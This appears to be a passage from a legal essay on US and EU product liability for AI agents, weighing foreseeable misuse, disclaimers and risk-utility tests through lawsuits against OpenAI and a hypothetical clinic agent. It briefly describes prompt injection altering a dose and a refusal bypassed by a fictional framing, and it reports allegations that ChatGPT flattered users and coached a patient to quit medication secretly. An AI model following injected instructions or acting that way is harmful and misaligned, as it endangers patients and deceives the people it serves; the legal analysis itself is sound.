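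Foreseeability alone doesn't explain these results, since brewers know that children often throw bottles. The courts seem to expect makers to design for carelessness, but to hold users responsible for deliberate abuse, even when it is fairly predictable. The clinic falls between the two. It chose to use the agent outside its intended domain, but it wanted the agent to work properly, whereas the boy presumably meant to break the bottle.

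What a manufacturer should foresee also changes over time. In the summer of 1998, eleven American children died after becoming trapped in car trunks, and federal regulators then required new cars to have an inside trunk release from September 2001. A manufacturer that omitted the release today could not claim that entrapment was unforeseeable.

### What misuse does to a claim

Whether misuse bars recovery or only reduces damages depends on the state, as two cases about hand-held grinders show. In Campbell Hausfeld v. Johnson (2018), a man was cutting metal when the disc broke apart and hit him in the face. He had ignored several instructions, including those about a guard and safety glasses. The Indiana Supreme Court held that misuse is a complete defense, and he recovered nothing. In Jimenez v. Sears, Roebuck (1995), another man was injured when the disc on his grinder shattered. The Arizona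 Supreme Court held that the jury should weigh any misuse against the seller's fault and reduce the damages accordingly.

| State | Effect of misuse |
| --- | --- |
| Maryland | Can show that the product was not defective, or that a defect did not cause the injury |
| Indiana | Defeats the claim if the seller could not reasonably have expected it |
| Michigan | Defeats the claim unless it was reasonably foreseeable, which the judge decides |
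| Arizona | Reduces damages by the user's share of the fault |
| California | Defeats the claim only if it was so extraordinary that it counts as the sole cause; otherwise it can reduce damages |

Recovery would be especially difficult for the clinic's patient in Indiana, because the state's statute covers misuse by the injured person "or any other person". The clinic's misuse could defeat the patient's claim even if the patient never used the agent. The patient would have to show that the developer should have expected clinics to use it this way. California's rule currently matters most for chatbots because most of the suits against OpenAI are there.

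### What the terms can exclude

Terms of use are a contract, and the patient never agreed to them. They would be weak protection even against someone who had. In Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors (1960), a new Plymouth's steering failed and the buyer's wife was injured. Fine print in the sales contract limited Chrysler's responsibility to replacing defective parts. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the limit and let both her and her husband recover. Section 18 of the 1998 Restatement states the general rule that a seller's disclaimer does not bar or reduce a valid product liability claim for injury to a person.

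The terms do matter between the developer and the clinic. A developer can usually limit what it owes a business customer for purely financial losses. If the agent had sent the clinic's invoices to the wrong address, the contract might well settle the dispute. The developer can also require the clinic to reimburse it for claims that arise from forbidden uses. This shifts the cost to the clinic without reducing the patient's award, but a small clinic may be unable to pay.

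The developer can use the terms against the patient mainly as evidence. They show what the developer intended the agent to be used for, and in some states they help define misuse. Michigan's statute, for example, counts use contrary to the maker's instructions as misuse. But in American courts and under the European directive, a written exclusion also suggests that the developer had thought of the use.

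The developer could prohibit "high-risk activities" in general without naming particular uses. A general ban would give jurors less evidence of what the developer had foreseen, but it would also tell customers less about what to avoid. In either case, jurors will want to know whether the developer enforced the rule. If thousands of customers broke it every day and the developer never suspended an account, the exclusion will look like a formality.

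### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In November, the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the service, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. It cited its user agreement, which requires teenagers to have a parent's permission and forbids users to bypass safeguards or discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI also said the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and had not caused his death.

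The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied publicly that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. Before OpenAI answered, his firm, Edelson PC, had alleged in its *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, while telling the model to take extra care.

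If those allegations are true, OpenAI instructed the model to continue a conversation that OpenAI's terms prohibited, which would badly weaken the misuse defense. The complaint also alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline.

OpenAI would have particular trouble arguing that the use was "unforeseeable", since it could hardly have banned conversations about suicide without foreseeing them. Defendants tend to list every available defense in an answer, so the company may not press this one. Its causation argument is stronger, because the referrals to help are evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time. OpenAI can also cite Daniell, where a judge declined to require a manufacturer to design for a suicide attempt. But the missing latch in that case had no bearing on the woman's state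 of mind, whereas the Raines object to how ChatGPT responded to their son's state of mind.

Raine is now among the coordinated California suits, and no judge appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defense by early December.

### The suits over medical advice

The real cases closest to the clinic's are about health. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The plaintiffs say that it nevertheless diagnosed illnesses and planned treatments. Their claims about the conversations and their effects are so far only allegations.

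Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes a gradual change in how GPT-4o answered him. In October 2024, when he asked why his thigh went numb, it suggested causes and told him to see a healthcare provider. By the following spring, it was giving him doses for supplements and rarely reminding him to see a professional.

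In June 2025 Winters had severe dizzy spells, one while preaching. GPT-4o allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder, approved of his staying in a recliner and told him he would need eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious. On 13 July he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors attributed to lack of movement.

The complaint also contains facts that help OpenAI. Paramedics examined Winters after the spell in church and thought he was stable. Members of his congregation told him to go to the hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. His lawyers use the same facts to argue that the chatbot had turned him against good advice, and they quote it praising his decision to stay at home as "incredibly brave".

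Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 at 31. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). The plan allegedly took her from 400 milligrams a day to nothing. No court has tested the claim that the plan contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). The family's law firm says the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026).

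Wan's parents also say that OpenAI set a hard limit for copyright but let users override its guidance on medicine, much as Tesla's software enforced seatbelt use but did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was intended for.

Both suits accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a license. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* puts that allegation at the centre of the Wan case, and Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. The allegation is risky in a product-defect case because medical care is a service, and the more a chatbot resembles a doctor, the more easily OpenAI can argue that strict product liability doesn't apply. Winters's eight claims include negligence and violations of consumer protection and privacy laws, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged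 Him From Seeking Medical Care*, so his case does not depend on strict product liability.

Winters and Wan each had many chances to disregard what they read, and a jury may assign them some of the blame. The clinic's patient, by contrast, had no conversation with the agent and only took the drug that the pharmacy supplied.

### Evidence that a use was foreseeable

In Iliades v. Dieffenbacher (2018), a case about a worker trapped in an industrial press, the Michigan Supreme Court said that foreseeability depends on whether the maker knew or should have known of the misuse, not on how reckless the user was. For most products, a plaintiff has to show this indirectly. AI developers keep much better records of what their customers do, and those logs may show directly whether the developer knew of the misuse. Tesla's log of McGee's strikeouts served the same purpose in Benavides.

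In January 2026 OpenAI reported that 40 million users a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Winters's complaint gives the figure as hundreds of millions a day, which looks like a mistake because The Next Web gives that as the weekly figure. Meetali Jain, one of Winters's lawyers, has said that OpenAI knew people were using its product as "a de facto medical triage system", according to Dataconomy (2026).

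OpenAI can argue that most health questions are harmless, and that a question about a sore throat did not put it on notice that someone would abandon a seizure drug. The parties would then dispute how broadly to describe the use. Moran helps the plaintiffs, because the court asked only whether a flame might be near the cologne. A judge who asked whether OpenAI should have expected this particular plan for this drug would require more than that court did.

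The clinic's developer might know less than OpenAI. Businesses often insist that the supplier not read their data, so the developer might not have seen the refill orders. But it would know the account name, and it might have approved a connection to patient-records software. It could also learn a good deal by counting how often its agents open pharmacy websites, without anyone reading a prescription.

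A developer's own safety work can also be evidence that it could foresee a use. Winters's lawyers cite OpenAI's statement in August 2024 that it had involved more than a hundred experts, including some in healthcare, before deploying GPT-4o. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health conversations, which it built with 262 physicians. This work shows that OpenAI did not consider health conversations a remote use of its models.

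The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose in May 2025, make a sharper version of this argument. They say that ChatGPT gave him detailed advice on drug doses and combinations, and that such personal medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. PPC Land reports that their complaint also alleges that an earlier model had refused his questions about drugs. If both claims are true, OpenAI had recognized the danger and already had a product that avoided it. OpenAI says that the conversations took place on a version it no longer offers and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

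Using safety tests this way is unfair in one respect, because a developer that studied no risks would leave no such evidence. Partly to address this, the rule covers what a maker should have known as well as what it did know, so ignorance is not a defense when the danger was easy to find. In practice, though, a plaintiff would still rather have a memo showing what the developer knew than have to argue about what it should have known.

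Marketing can make a use foreseeable even when the terms forbid it, much as Ford's marketing of the Cougar's speed made fast driving foreseeable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and invites people to upload their medical records. This is strong evidence that it now expects medical questions, although it describes the service as supporting medical care, not replacing it. The launch came a month before Wan died but six months after Winters's embolism, so it does little to show what OpenAI was inviting when Winters used GPT-4o.

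Earlier incidents also count toward foreseeability, if there are enough of them and they are similar. In Port Authority v. Arcadian (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued companies that made the type of fertilizer terrorists used in the 1993 bomb. It cited earlier fertilizer bombings, including one in Wisconsin in 1970. A federal appeals court thought the danger was still remote, because the only American attack had happened decades before and the others were abroad. Complaints against chatbot developers are now far more numerous than those earlier bombings.

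Courts normally judge foreseeability as of the time of sale. That works well for a bottle of beer, which the brewer no longer controls once it is sold. But a developer runs its agent on its own computers and supplies it again every day, so a plaintiff will argue that the developer must take account of what it has learned since the first sale. No appeals court seems to have decided this question for an AI system.

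### Whether the doctrine still excludes anything

Developers have a serious objection to using foreseeability as the test, because if every use is foreseeable, the doctrine doesn't limit liability at all. A forklift can be misused in a few dozen ways, but an agent will accept almost any request. Its developer knows this, and with enough customers, nearly every request will eventually come up. The developer would then be close to being the public's insurer, which courts have always said a manufacturer is not.

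Foreseeability is only part of what a plaintiff has to prove. In Texas or Ohio, the clinic's patient would also have to prove that a safer design was feasible. If the developer could not have recognized prescription orders, or could have stopped them only by making the agent much less useful to everyone else, the patient should lose even if the refills were predictable. This argument is weaker in states such as Kansas and Nevada, which do not formally require proof of a safer design.

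The word "reasonably" also limits which uses a developer must guard against. A request that one customer in ten million makes is nearly certain to occur on a popular service, but under Hand's formula a rare use that risks only a minor loss will not justify an expensive precaution. A developer can use its logs to prove that a use was rare, while a brewer has no comparable way to show how seldom children throw its bottles.

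Developers can also change what is foreseeable. If the agent refused refill requests and the clinic got around the refusal by describing the prescription as a fictional example, the developer would have a much stronger argument that this was abuse it did not have to allow for. If the trick became common, however, the developer would have to respond to it.

These answers don't fully meet the objection. Judges use foreseeability to dismiss weak cases early, before the parties have spent much on experts. If it no longer screens out any cases, more will go to a jury, including many that the developer ought to win, and each will be expensive. Michigan's rule that a judge decides foreseeability helps only if some uses could still be found unforeseeable. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on foreseeability as a filter, but it doesn't justify excusing developers from liability for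 uses they can see in their own records.

### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on the safety of AI, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The inclusion of other systems makes the definition well suited to agents, which increasingly receive their instructions from other software. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use.

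The Act defines a system's intended purpose by everything the provider has supplied, including promotional material, so a sales page that advertises a wide range of uses would weaken terms of use that exclude some of them.

In another respect, the Act gives the terms more force than American tort law does. If the clinic made the agent a high-risk system by changing its purpose, the clinic would take over the provider's duties under the Act. The original developer would normally have to help by handing over technical information, but not if it had clearly prohibited the change, as an explicit exclusion of clinical use could do.

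It would not relieve the developer of liability to the patient. Compensation falls under the new product liability directive, which does not let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. The directive's preamble counts misuse as reasonably foreseeable use when it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives as examples a machine operator's lapse of concentration and the behavior of children. Ellsworth would probably have won under that wording, and the boy with the bottle might have had a better chance than he did in Massachusetts.

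### Careless and vulnerable users

The clinic is a careless user, a kind courts see often. Its staff may have checked the first hundred refills, found them all correct and stopped checking. An agent that is usually right encourages people to stop checking, so a developer should expect it. The developer can fairly ask more of a medical business than of a person at home, and a jury is likely to put much of the blame on the clinic. That affects how the damages are divided, but the clinic's carelessness would still be foreseeable.

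Developers often exclude vulnerable users by category. OpenAI requires teenagers to have a parent's permission, much as lighter manufacturers say their lighters are for adults. Courts have split over the lighter manufacturers' position. In Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword (1998), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a lighter could be defective for lacking a child-resistant mechanism even though the maker intended it only for adults. In Phillips v. Cricket Lighters (2003), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected a strict liability claim over a fire started by a two-year-old, because the child was not an intended user, but allowed a negligence claim to continue.

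The maker could face a trial under either approach. Teenagers who do their homework with ChatGPT are much easier to foresee than toddlers who find a lighter in a purse, and the Raines allege that millions of teenagers use ChatGPT this way.

A lighter also gives its maker no information about who is holding it, whereas Winters uploaded his medical records and told GPT-4o that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. In another 2026 suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT gave him unlicensed advice on treating his mental health and that a crisis followed, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. OpenAI could argue that it can't design for each person's psychology, and it would have a point about Winters's unusual circumstances. His lawyers answer that the design mirrored whatever a user brought to it, which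 in his case was religious faith. On their theory, it would have treated a different user's obsession the same way.

### Malicious users

Courts are most reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable when the user meant to hurt somebody. In *Arcadian*, the court thought the bombers' actions broke the causal link between the fertilizer companies and the damage. OpenAI takes a similar position in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that OpenAI faced a new suit in November 2026 alleging that ChatGPT had given a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

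Under an important exception in section 449 of the Restatement (Second), a third party's crime does not protect a defendant if the likelihood of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that issues the same key for every room can't avoid liability for a theft because a burglar committed it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, conclude that developers have significant exposure when third parties misuse their models. They also think that how courts will treat such claims is very uncertain and that states may diverge sharply. Both conclusions seem right. Fertilizer is a poor comparison for a model whose developer has tested it and found that it gives some help with violence, but a developer can't be expected to detect a patient criminal who asks only innocent questions.

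The claim is stronger when the developer knows that a specific user is dangerous. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe said that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She had reported him, and OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The first claim in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) on her behalf is negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a known drunk. This theory does not require proof that the design was bad for everyone, and it depends on the developer's continuing control over access, which a fertilizer company loses when it sells the bag.

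Unlike a trunk or a bottle, an agent can be misused by a criminal who is not its user. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them. Suppose a fraudster had used this attack to change the patient's dose. The developer would call it an unforeseeable crime by a stranger. The patient would answer that developers routinely test their agents for this attack before release, which makes it one of the hazards that section 449 covers. The developer could still use a ban on clinical use to argue that the clinic was at fault, but the ban would not excuse a design that let the agent follow instructions in a stranger's email.

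## Weighing the risk of an open-ended agent against its usefulness

In states that apply the risk-utility test, a patient who shows that the developer should have expected clinics to use its office agent for refills must also identify a safer version of the agent. The added safety must have been worth the extra expense and any loss of useful work.

### The barge case

Learned Hand's formula, B < P × L, comes from a shipping case. In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. She sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke loose.

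In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947), the court had to decide whether the company responsible for a barge that broke away shared the blame. Hand defined P as the probability that the barge would break away, L as the resulting loss and B as the burden of adequate precautions.

Hand put no numbers on these. He noted that the danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbor. He also counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, when the danger was greatest, and left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

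In a design case, a safer design seldom removes all the harm, so the comparison becomes:

B < (P₀ × L₀) − (P₁ × L₁)

P₀ × L₀ is the expected harm from the design the maker sold, and P₁ × L₁ is the expected harm from the design the plaintiff proposes. B is the added burden of the proposed design, including lost usefulness.

### Comparing two versions of the agent

That formula does not include the product's total value. Courts generally describe the test as weighing a product's risks against its utility, according to a national survey of appellate decisions reported in *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, but they mean juries to weigh only the costs and benefits of the particular feature that the plaintiff says was missing. Owen (1997), in *Toward a Proper Test for Design Defectiveness*, calls this "micro-balancing". The notes to a model jury charge from New Jersey Courts quote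 Owen's version of the question, which is whether leaving out the feature "was, on balance, right or wrong".

The outcome of most AI cases would depend on whether the jury weighs the agent's total benefits against its total harm or compares the agent with a slightly different one. Suppose the office agent saves its customers $2 billion a year and injures people at a cost of $15 million. If a jury weighed those two totals, the developer would win every time, even if a trivial change would have prevented all the injuries. A jury that compares the agent with a slightly different one can ignore all of the $2 billion except the part the change would eliminate.

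The plaintiff also cannot argue that the whole category of product is defective. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes a possible exception for products with very low social value, but an agent that does a large share of an office's paperwork is plainly not one of them.

Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reprints, jurors should consider how serious and how likely the potential harm is, whether a safer design was feasible when the maker produced the product, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. A better alternative design is not always enough to establish a defect. Under the New Jersey charge, the product must also have been not reasonably safe without that alternative.

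### The clinic's figures

The figures are invented. Many clinics use the agent for refills despite the terms, and its wrong orders injure ten patients a year. Each injury costs $1.5 million, so the expected harm is $15 million a year. The patient's lawyers consider three changes.

| Change to the agent | Harm avoided per year | Cost per year | Benefit minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clearer warning | $1.5 million (10%) | $0.2 million | $1.3 million |
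| A check that stops prescription actions | $10.5 million (70%) | $7 million | $3.5 million |
| Removing the agent's power to act | $14.25 million (95%) | $60 million | −$45.75 million |

The warning is cheap but would prevent only one of the ten injuries. The check costs $3 million a year to build and run, and it mistakenly blocks $4 million of useful work, such as paying a drug wholesaler's invoice or filing an insurance form that lists someone's medicines. It passes because it avoids $10.5 million of harm, which is more than the $7 million total. Removing the agent's power to act would prevent nearly every injury, but the agent could then only draft orders for someone else to send. That proposal fails badly because customers would lose most of what they pay for.

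The developer can't reject the check just because the warning is cheaper. Even with the warning, $13.5 million of harm would remain. If the check stopped 70 percent of that, it would avoid $9.45 million, which is still more than it costs.

The developer would do better to challenge the estimate of useful work lost. Suppose the agent performs 100 million tasks a year for all its customers, the check wrongly stops 1 percent of them, and each stoppage wastes $4 of somebody's time, which gives the $4 million. If the check wrongly stops 2 percent, the loss doubles to $8 million and the total cost rises to $11 million, $0.5 million more than the check's benefit. A difference of one percentage point in the check's error rate would then determine whether the agent was defective.

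The result is also sensitive to the number of injuries. The check would barely pass at seven injuries a year, when it would avoid $7.35 million of harm, and fail at six, when it would avoid $6.3 million. A patient who can't find out how many other people the agent has hurt can't do this calculation, so the developer's incident records would matter a great deal.

The $4 million excludes the value of the refills. Clinics presumably like having the agent do them, and the developer might want to count that as usefulness the check would eliminate. But the developer's own terms prohibit this use, so citing its benefits to defend the design would be awkward, and there seems to be no reported case on whether a court should count them. A developer whose terms did not mention medicine would not have this problem.

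A jury would probably reach its answer less formally. In Tincher v. Omega Flex (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that defect is ordinarily a question for the jury unless reasonable minds could not differ. Under that standard, a judge could reject the proposal to remove the agent's power to act, but the question of the check is close enough that a jury would have to decide it.

### Proving that a safer agent was possible

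The law allows a fairly broad range of alternatives. Herbosch would include an agent with different training data, one built with a different technique, and one with a better interface for human supervision. A product with no AI may also count, but it might not be a reasonable substitute if it lacks the advantages that made customers want AI.

Plaintiffs can most easily prove that an alternative design was possible when the developer has already built it. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine a consumer AI application whose filters and other safeguards are off by default because people use it less when they can see them. After someone suffers serious harm, the plaintiffs show the jury internal emails and the results of A/B tests, which compare how two groups of users respond to different versions, and argue, "They didn't have to design it this way."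 This is a believable account of what the lawyers would look for, although a gloomy story is to be expected because Ulmer and colleagues work for a law firm, BakerHostetler, and are giving advice about managing risk.

An A/B test of the prescription check would be nearly ideal evidence for the clinic's patient. It would show how many prescription orders the check caught and how much ordinary work it interrupted, both of which the parties would otherwise argue about.

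Without such records, the patient's expert could put a simple filter between the agent and a dummy pharmacy website, then run a thousand refill requests and a thousand invoices through the filter to see whether it can tell them apart. It would be much harder to prove that better training would have made the agent copy doses more accurately. Nobody can know how a retrained model would behave without retraining it, and few people outside the developer have the data or computing power to do that. Plaintiffs will therefore tend to propose checks around a model rather than changes to the model itself, even if changing the model would be safer.

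Rare errors are also hard to prove. If the agent gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, a test of 1,000 orders has about a 90 percent chance of finding no errors. The expert could test far more orders, but the developer would then dispute whether they resembled real ones. The filter is easier to test because every prescription order in the sample shows whether it works.

The filter must also have been feasible when the developer designed the agent. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)*, discussing defamation by chatbots, treats a language model's design as free of defects if no better design was available at the time. An expert who builds the filter with a model released two years after the injury has shown very little about whether the developer could have built it.

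The agent's own records could also help. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use an AI system's operation as evidence of its makers' fault, without treating the system as a person. Courts would use its safety architecture to judge the standard of care and its predictions to judge foresight. If the agent's log showed that it had marked the dose as unusual and sent the order anyway, the patient could argue that stopping at that point would have imposed almost no burden.

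### When an agent has a thousand uses

Customers buy such an agent mainly for its generality, which also gives the developer its best argument against the plaintiff's proposed check. The check seems to sacrifice little usefulness because the jury considers it alone. But the developer's terms may exclude twenty fields, including law, engineering and finance, and someone injured in each could propose a similar check. If each check wrongly stopped a different 1 percent of tasks, together they would stop a fifth of everything the agent did. The agent might then be too annoying to use, even though each check might pass the risk-utility test by itself.

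Courts hear one injury at a time and have no good way to add these costs together. The developer can reduce the problem by showing the jury what its existing checks cost. The patient can answer that a single system could screen for all twenty fields, and that few of those fields involve tasks where a wrong digit can kill someone. Hand's approach supports the patient, since he required an attendant only when the barge was most likely to cause damage.

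Developers can also appeal to consumer choice. Ausness (2014) argues in *Danger Is My Business* that consumers should have access to a range of products, including cheaper, less safe ones, and that courts must balance cost and performance against safety. This makes sense for someone who buys a motorcycle and accepts the danger, but it works poorly for a patient who did not choose the agent and may not have known the clinic was using one. The clinic's choice is not very well informed either. In *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, Hylton (2013) sees design liability as most useful where buyers can see a product's usefulness but not its risk. The clinic sees every day how much time the agent saves, but may not notice a tenfold error until one hurts somebody.

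### Fixes that cause other injuries

The alternative design the patient proposes has to make the agent safer overall. New Jersey Courts describe the alternative a plaintiff needs as "practical, feasible, and safer overall", and in their notes they treat a design that makes the product more dangerous as obviously unreasonable. A machine guard that saves fingers but sometimes traps an arm might fail this requirement.

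AI developers will often be able to make this argument. A check that stops prescription orders also delays them, so some patients will miss doses. If the delays injure two people a year at $1.5 million each, the check's net benefit falls from $10.5 million to $7.5 million, and the check barely passes. With three such injuries, it fails. Retraining the model could have wider effects, since a model that has learned to avoid medical subjects might stop passing on an urgent message about an allergy.

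Sometimes a design change helps some people and hurts others. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer trains an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that criminals can't use it to cause a pandemic. The training also makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists. A jury can compare those effects in principle, but its estimates of P and L would be little better than guesses. The biologists' loss is certain and spread over many people, while the pandemic is unlikely but would be enormous.

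The developer has to show that the side effects are real. It can't defeat every proposal by saying that models are complicated and any change might break something. It can run the old and new versions on the same tasks before releasing a change and count the errors, so a jury might reasonably ask to see the results.

### Agents that change after sale

California's instruction tells jurors to consider whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture". That is easier to apply to a forklift than to an agent that changes after it is sold. A clinic might subscribe in January, receive a new model in April and new instructions for it in May, and have the agent send the wrong dose in June. It makes sense to compare the safer design with the version that sent the dose, but there may be no copy of that version left to test. Herbosch notes that the defect must have been present when the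 buyer got control of the product, which is hard to establish if the system keeps learning in use.

Continuous updating also makes safety improvements cheaper. Ford had to find and modify every car on the road to correct a design, whereas a developer that runs its own agent can add a safety check for every customer at once. The burden of precautions, B in Hand's formula, is therefore lower for as long as the agent is in service.

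Peck expects over-the-air updates, hidden capabilities and hacking to change product liability more deeply. Peck predicts that the requirement to prove a reasonable alternative design will not last long, and favors holding manufacturers to reasonable consumer expectations. This may underestimate the requirement, because updates leave a series of versions of the same product, and the differences between them are often good evidence of what the developer could have done.

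### Whether a better average excuses a bad failure

Suppose clinic staff typing the same orders by hand would injure 25 patients a year, and the agent injures 10. The developer could argue that the agent prevents 15 injuries a year and that the developer shouldn't have to pay for the 10 that remain.

Whether that is a good defense depends on what the patient proposes. If a person at the clinic would approve each order, the agent would still do the typing, and the clinic would keep the benefit of its accuracy. The 15 injuries avoided are then irrelevant, because both versions of the agent avoid them. But a check that stops prescription actions would send the work back to the staff, preventing seven of the agent's injuries and causing about 17 new ones. The earlier figures assumed that the staff would do this work safely. If they wouldn't, the developer's average is a complete defense against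 that proposal.

A gain in average safety excuses a particular failure only when preventing the failure would have meant losing that gain. Even if Autopilot made driving safer overall, that would be weak evidence on whether Tesla should have restricted it on roads like Card Sound Road. The relevant comparison is between the number of crashes Autosteer prevented on those roads and the number it caused there.

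Herbosch would let a court compare an agent's risks with those of people doing similar work when deciding whether the agent is reasonably safe, but the comparison would not be the only benchmark. That seems right, because an agent may make fewer mistakes than a nurse but stranger ones, such as a tenfold dose that a nurse might well notice. It would be odd to accept an easily preventable error because the agent is good at avoiding other kinds.

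The risk-utility test can also leave innocent people without compensation. Even if the developer adopts the check, three patients a year will still be injured. However badly they are hurt, they have no design claim under the test unless someone can propose a further improvement that is worth its cost.

### What the clinic was led to expect

The consumer-expectations test does not require weighing an agent's risk against its usefulness. *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, decided by the Florida Supreme Court in 2015, explains why some judges prefer not to require it. William Aubin had mesothelioma, a cancer, and blamed asbestos that Union Carbide had processed. His lawyer presented no evidence of a safer design and told the trial judge that none was required. The jury awarded $14.2 million and an appeals court reversed, but the Florida Supreme Court sided with Aubin on the proper test for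 a design defect.

The court shared the Nebraska court's objection to making plaintiffs prove an alternative design, and added that they would have to prove more than negligence law requires. It also worried that the maker of a new kind of product could escape liability just because nobody had yet worked out how to make it safer. The same worry applies to AI agents, especially to failures that no developer knows how to prevent.

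The Florida Supreme Court mainly argued that a jury should judge a product against consumers' expectations because the manufacturer shapes those expectations through marketing and they help sell the product. If the clinic's developer advertised an agent that "takes care of all your paperwork", the patient could win even on the figures that make the check not worth its cost. Conversely, a developer that had prominently described its agent as unreliable with numbers could win even if the check was worth its cost. Herbosch notes that developers can influence what consumers expect by giving them enough information.

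But the consumer here is the clinic, not the patient. In Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people injured when a criminal turned fertilizer into a bomb, because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan calls such reasoning malformed, since the people with the most at stake had no say in what the farmer expected. The patient is in a stronger position than the bombing victims because the clinic wanted the agent to copy the dose correctly. The developer would still argue that a clinic that agreed to the terms should have expected nothing of the agent in medical work.

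Even in Florida, the patient might not get this test. In the 2020 appeal that brought risk-utility back, the trial judge had agreed to give the jury only the risk-utility test, as the manufacturer of a complex medical device had requested, according to Faegre Drinker (2020). An AI developer would surely ask for the same instruction. But *Aubin* lets both sides present evidence about safer designs and lets the defendant argue that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. According to *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, a casebook, most courts have fitted risk-utility analysis into a consumer-expectations framework. Jurors in many states would therefore hear about both the sales page and the $7 million.

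### The dispute over the right test

Ramakrishnan thinks design is often the wrong thing to examine. Developers design some parts of an AI system, such as the standing instructions they write for a model, but an automated process of trial and error produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. If a model has a dangerous tendency that nobody intended, the complaint may really be that the developer did too little testing before release. Ramakrishnan argues that jurors would deal with this complaint more clearly under negligence law, where they consider what a reasonably careful developer would have done, than if a judge asked them about "an alternative design", which addresses the same issue indirectly.

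Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. If an automated system flags clinics that send prescription orders, and the employee assigned to review the flags ignores them, the agent may have no design defect. Ramakrishnan also considers a separate model that watches a developer's other models for misuse. That model may not be part of any product the developer sold, so the patient's product claim could depend on how the developer arranged its computers. A negligence claim does not depend on whether the monitoring model was part of a product.

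Plaintiffs can often bring both design-defect and negligence claims, but Ramakrishnan doubts that jurors distinguish them. In Lambert v. General Motors (1998), a California court held that if a car's design was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it. A jury that has trouble with the design question could therefore also reject a good negligence claim.

The usual objection to negligence is that an injured person can't prove carelessness inside a company whose systems nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction rule, under which a case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. A tenfold dose might qualify, though the developer would say that nobody could legitimately expect safe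 performance in a field it had excluded.

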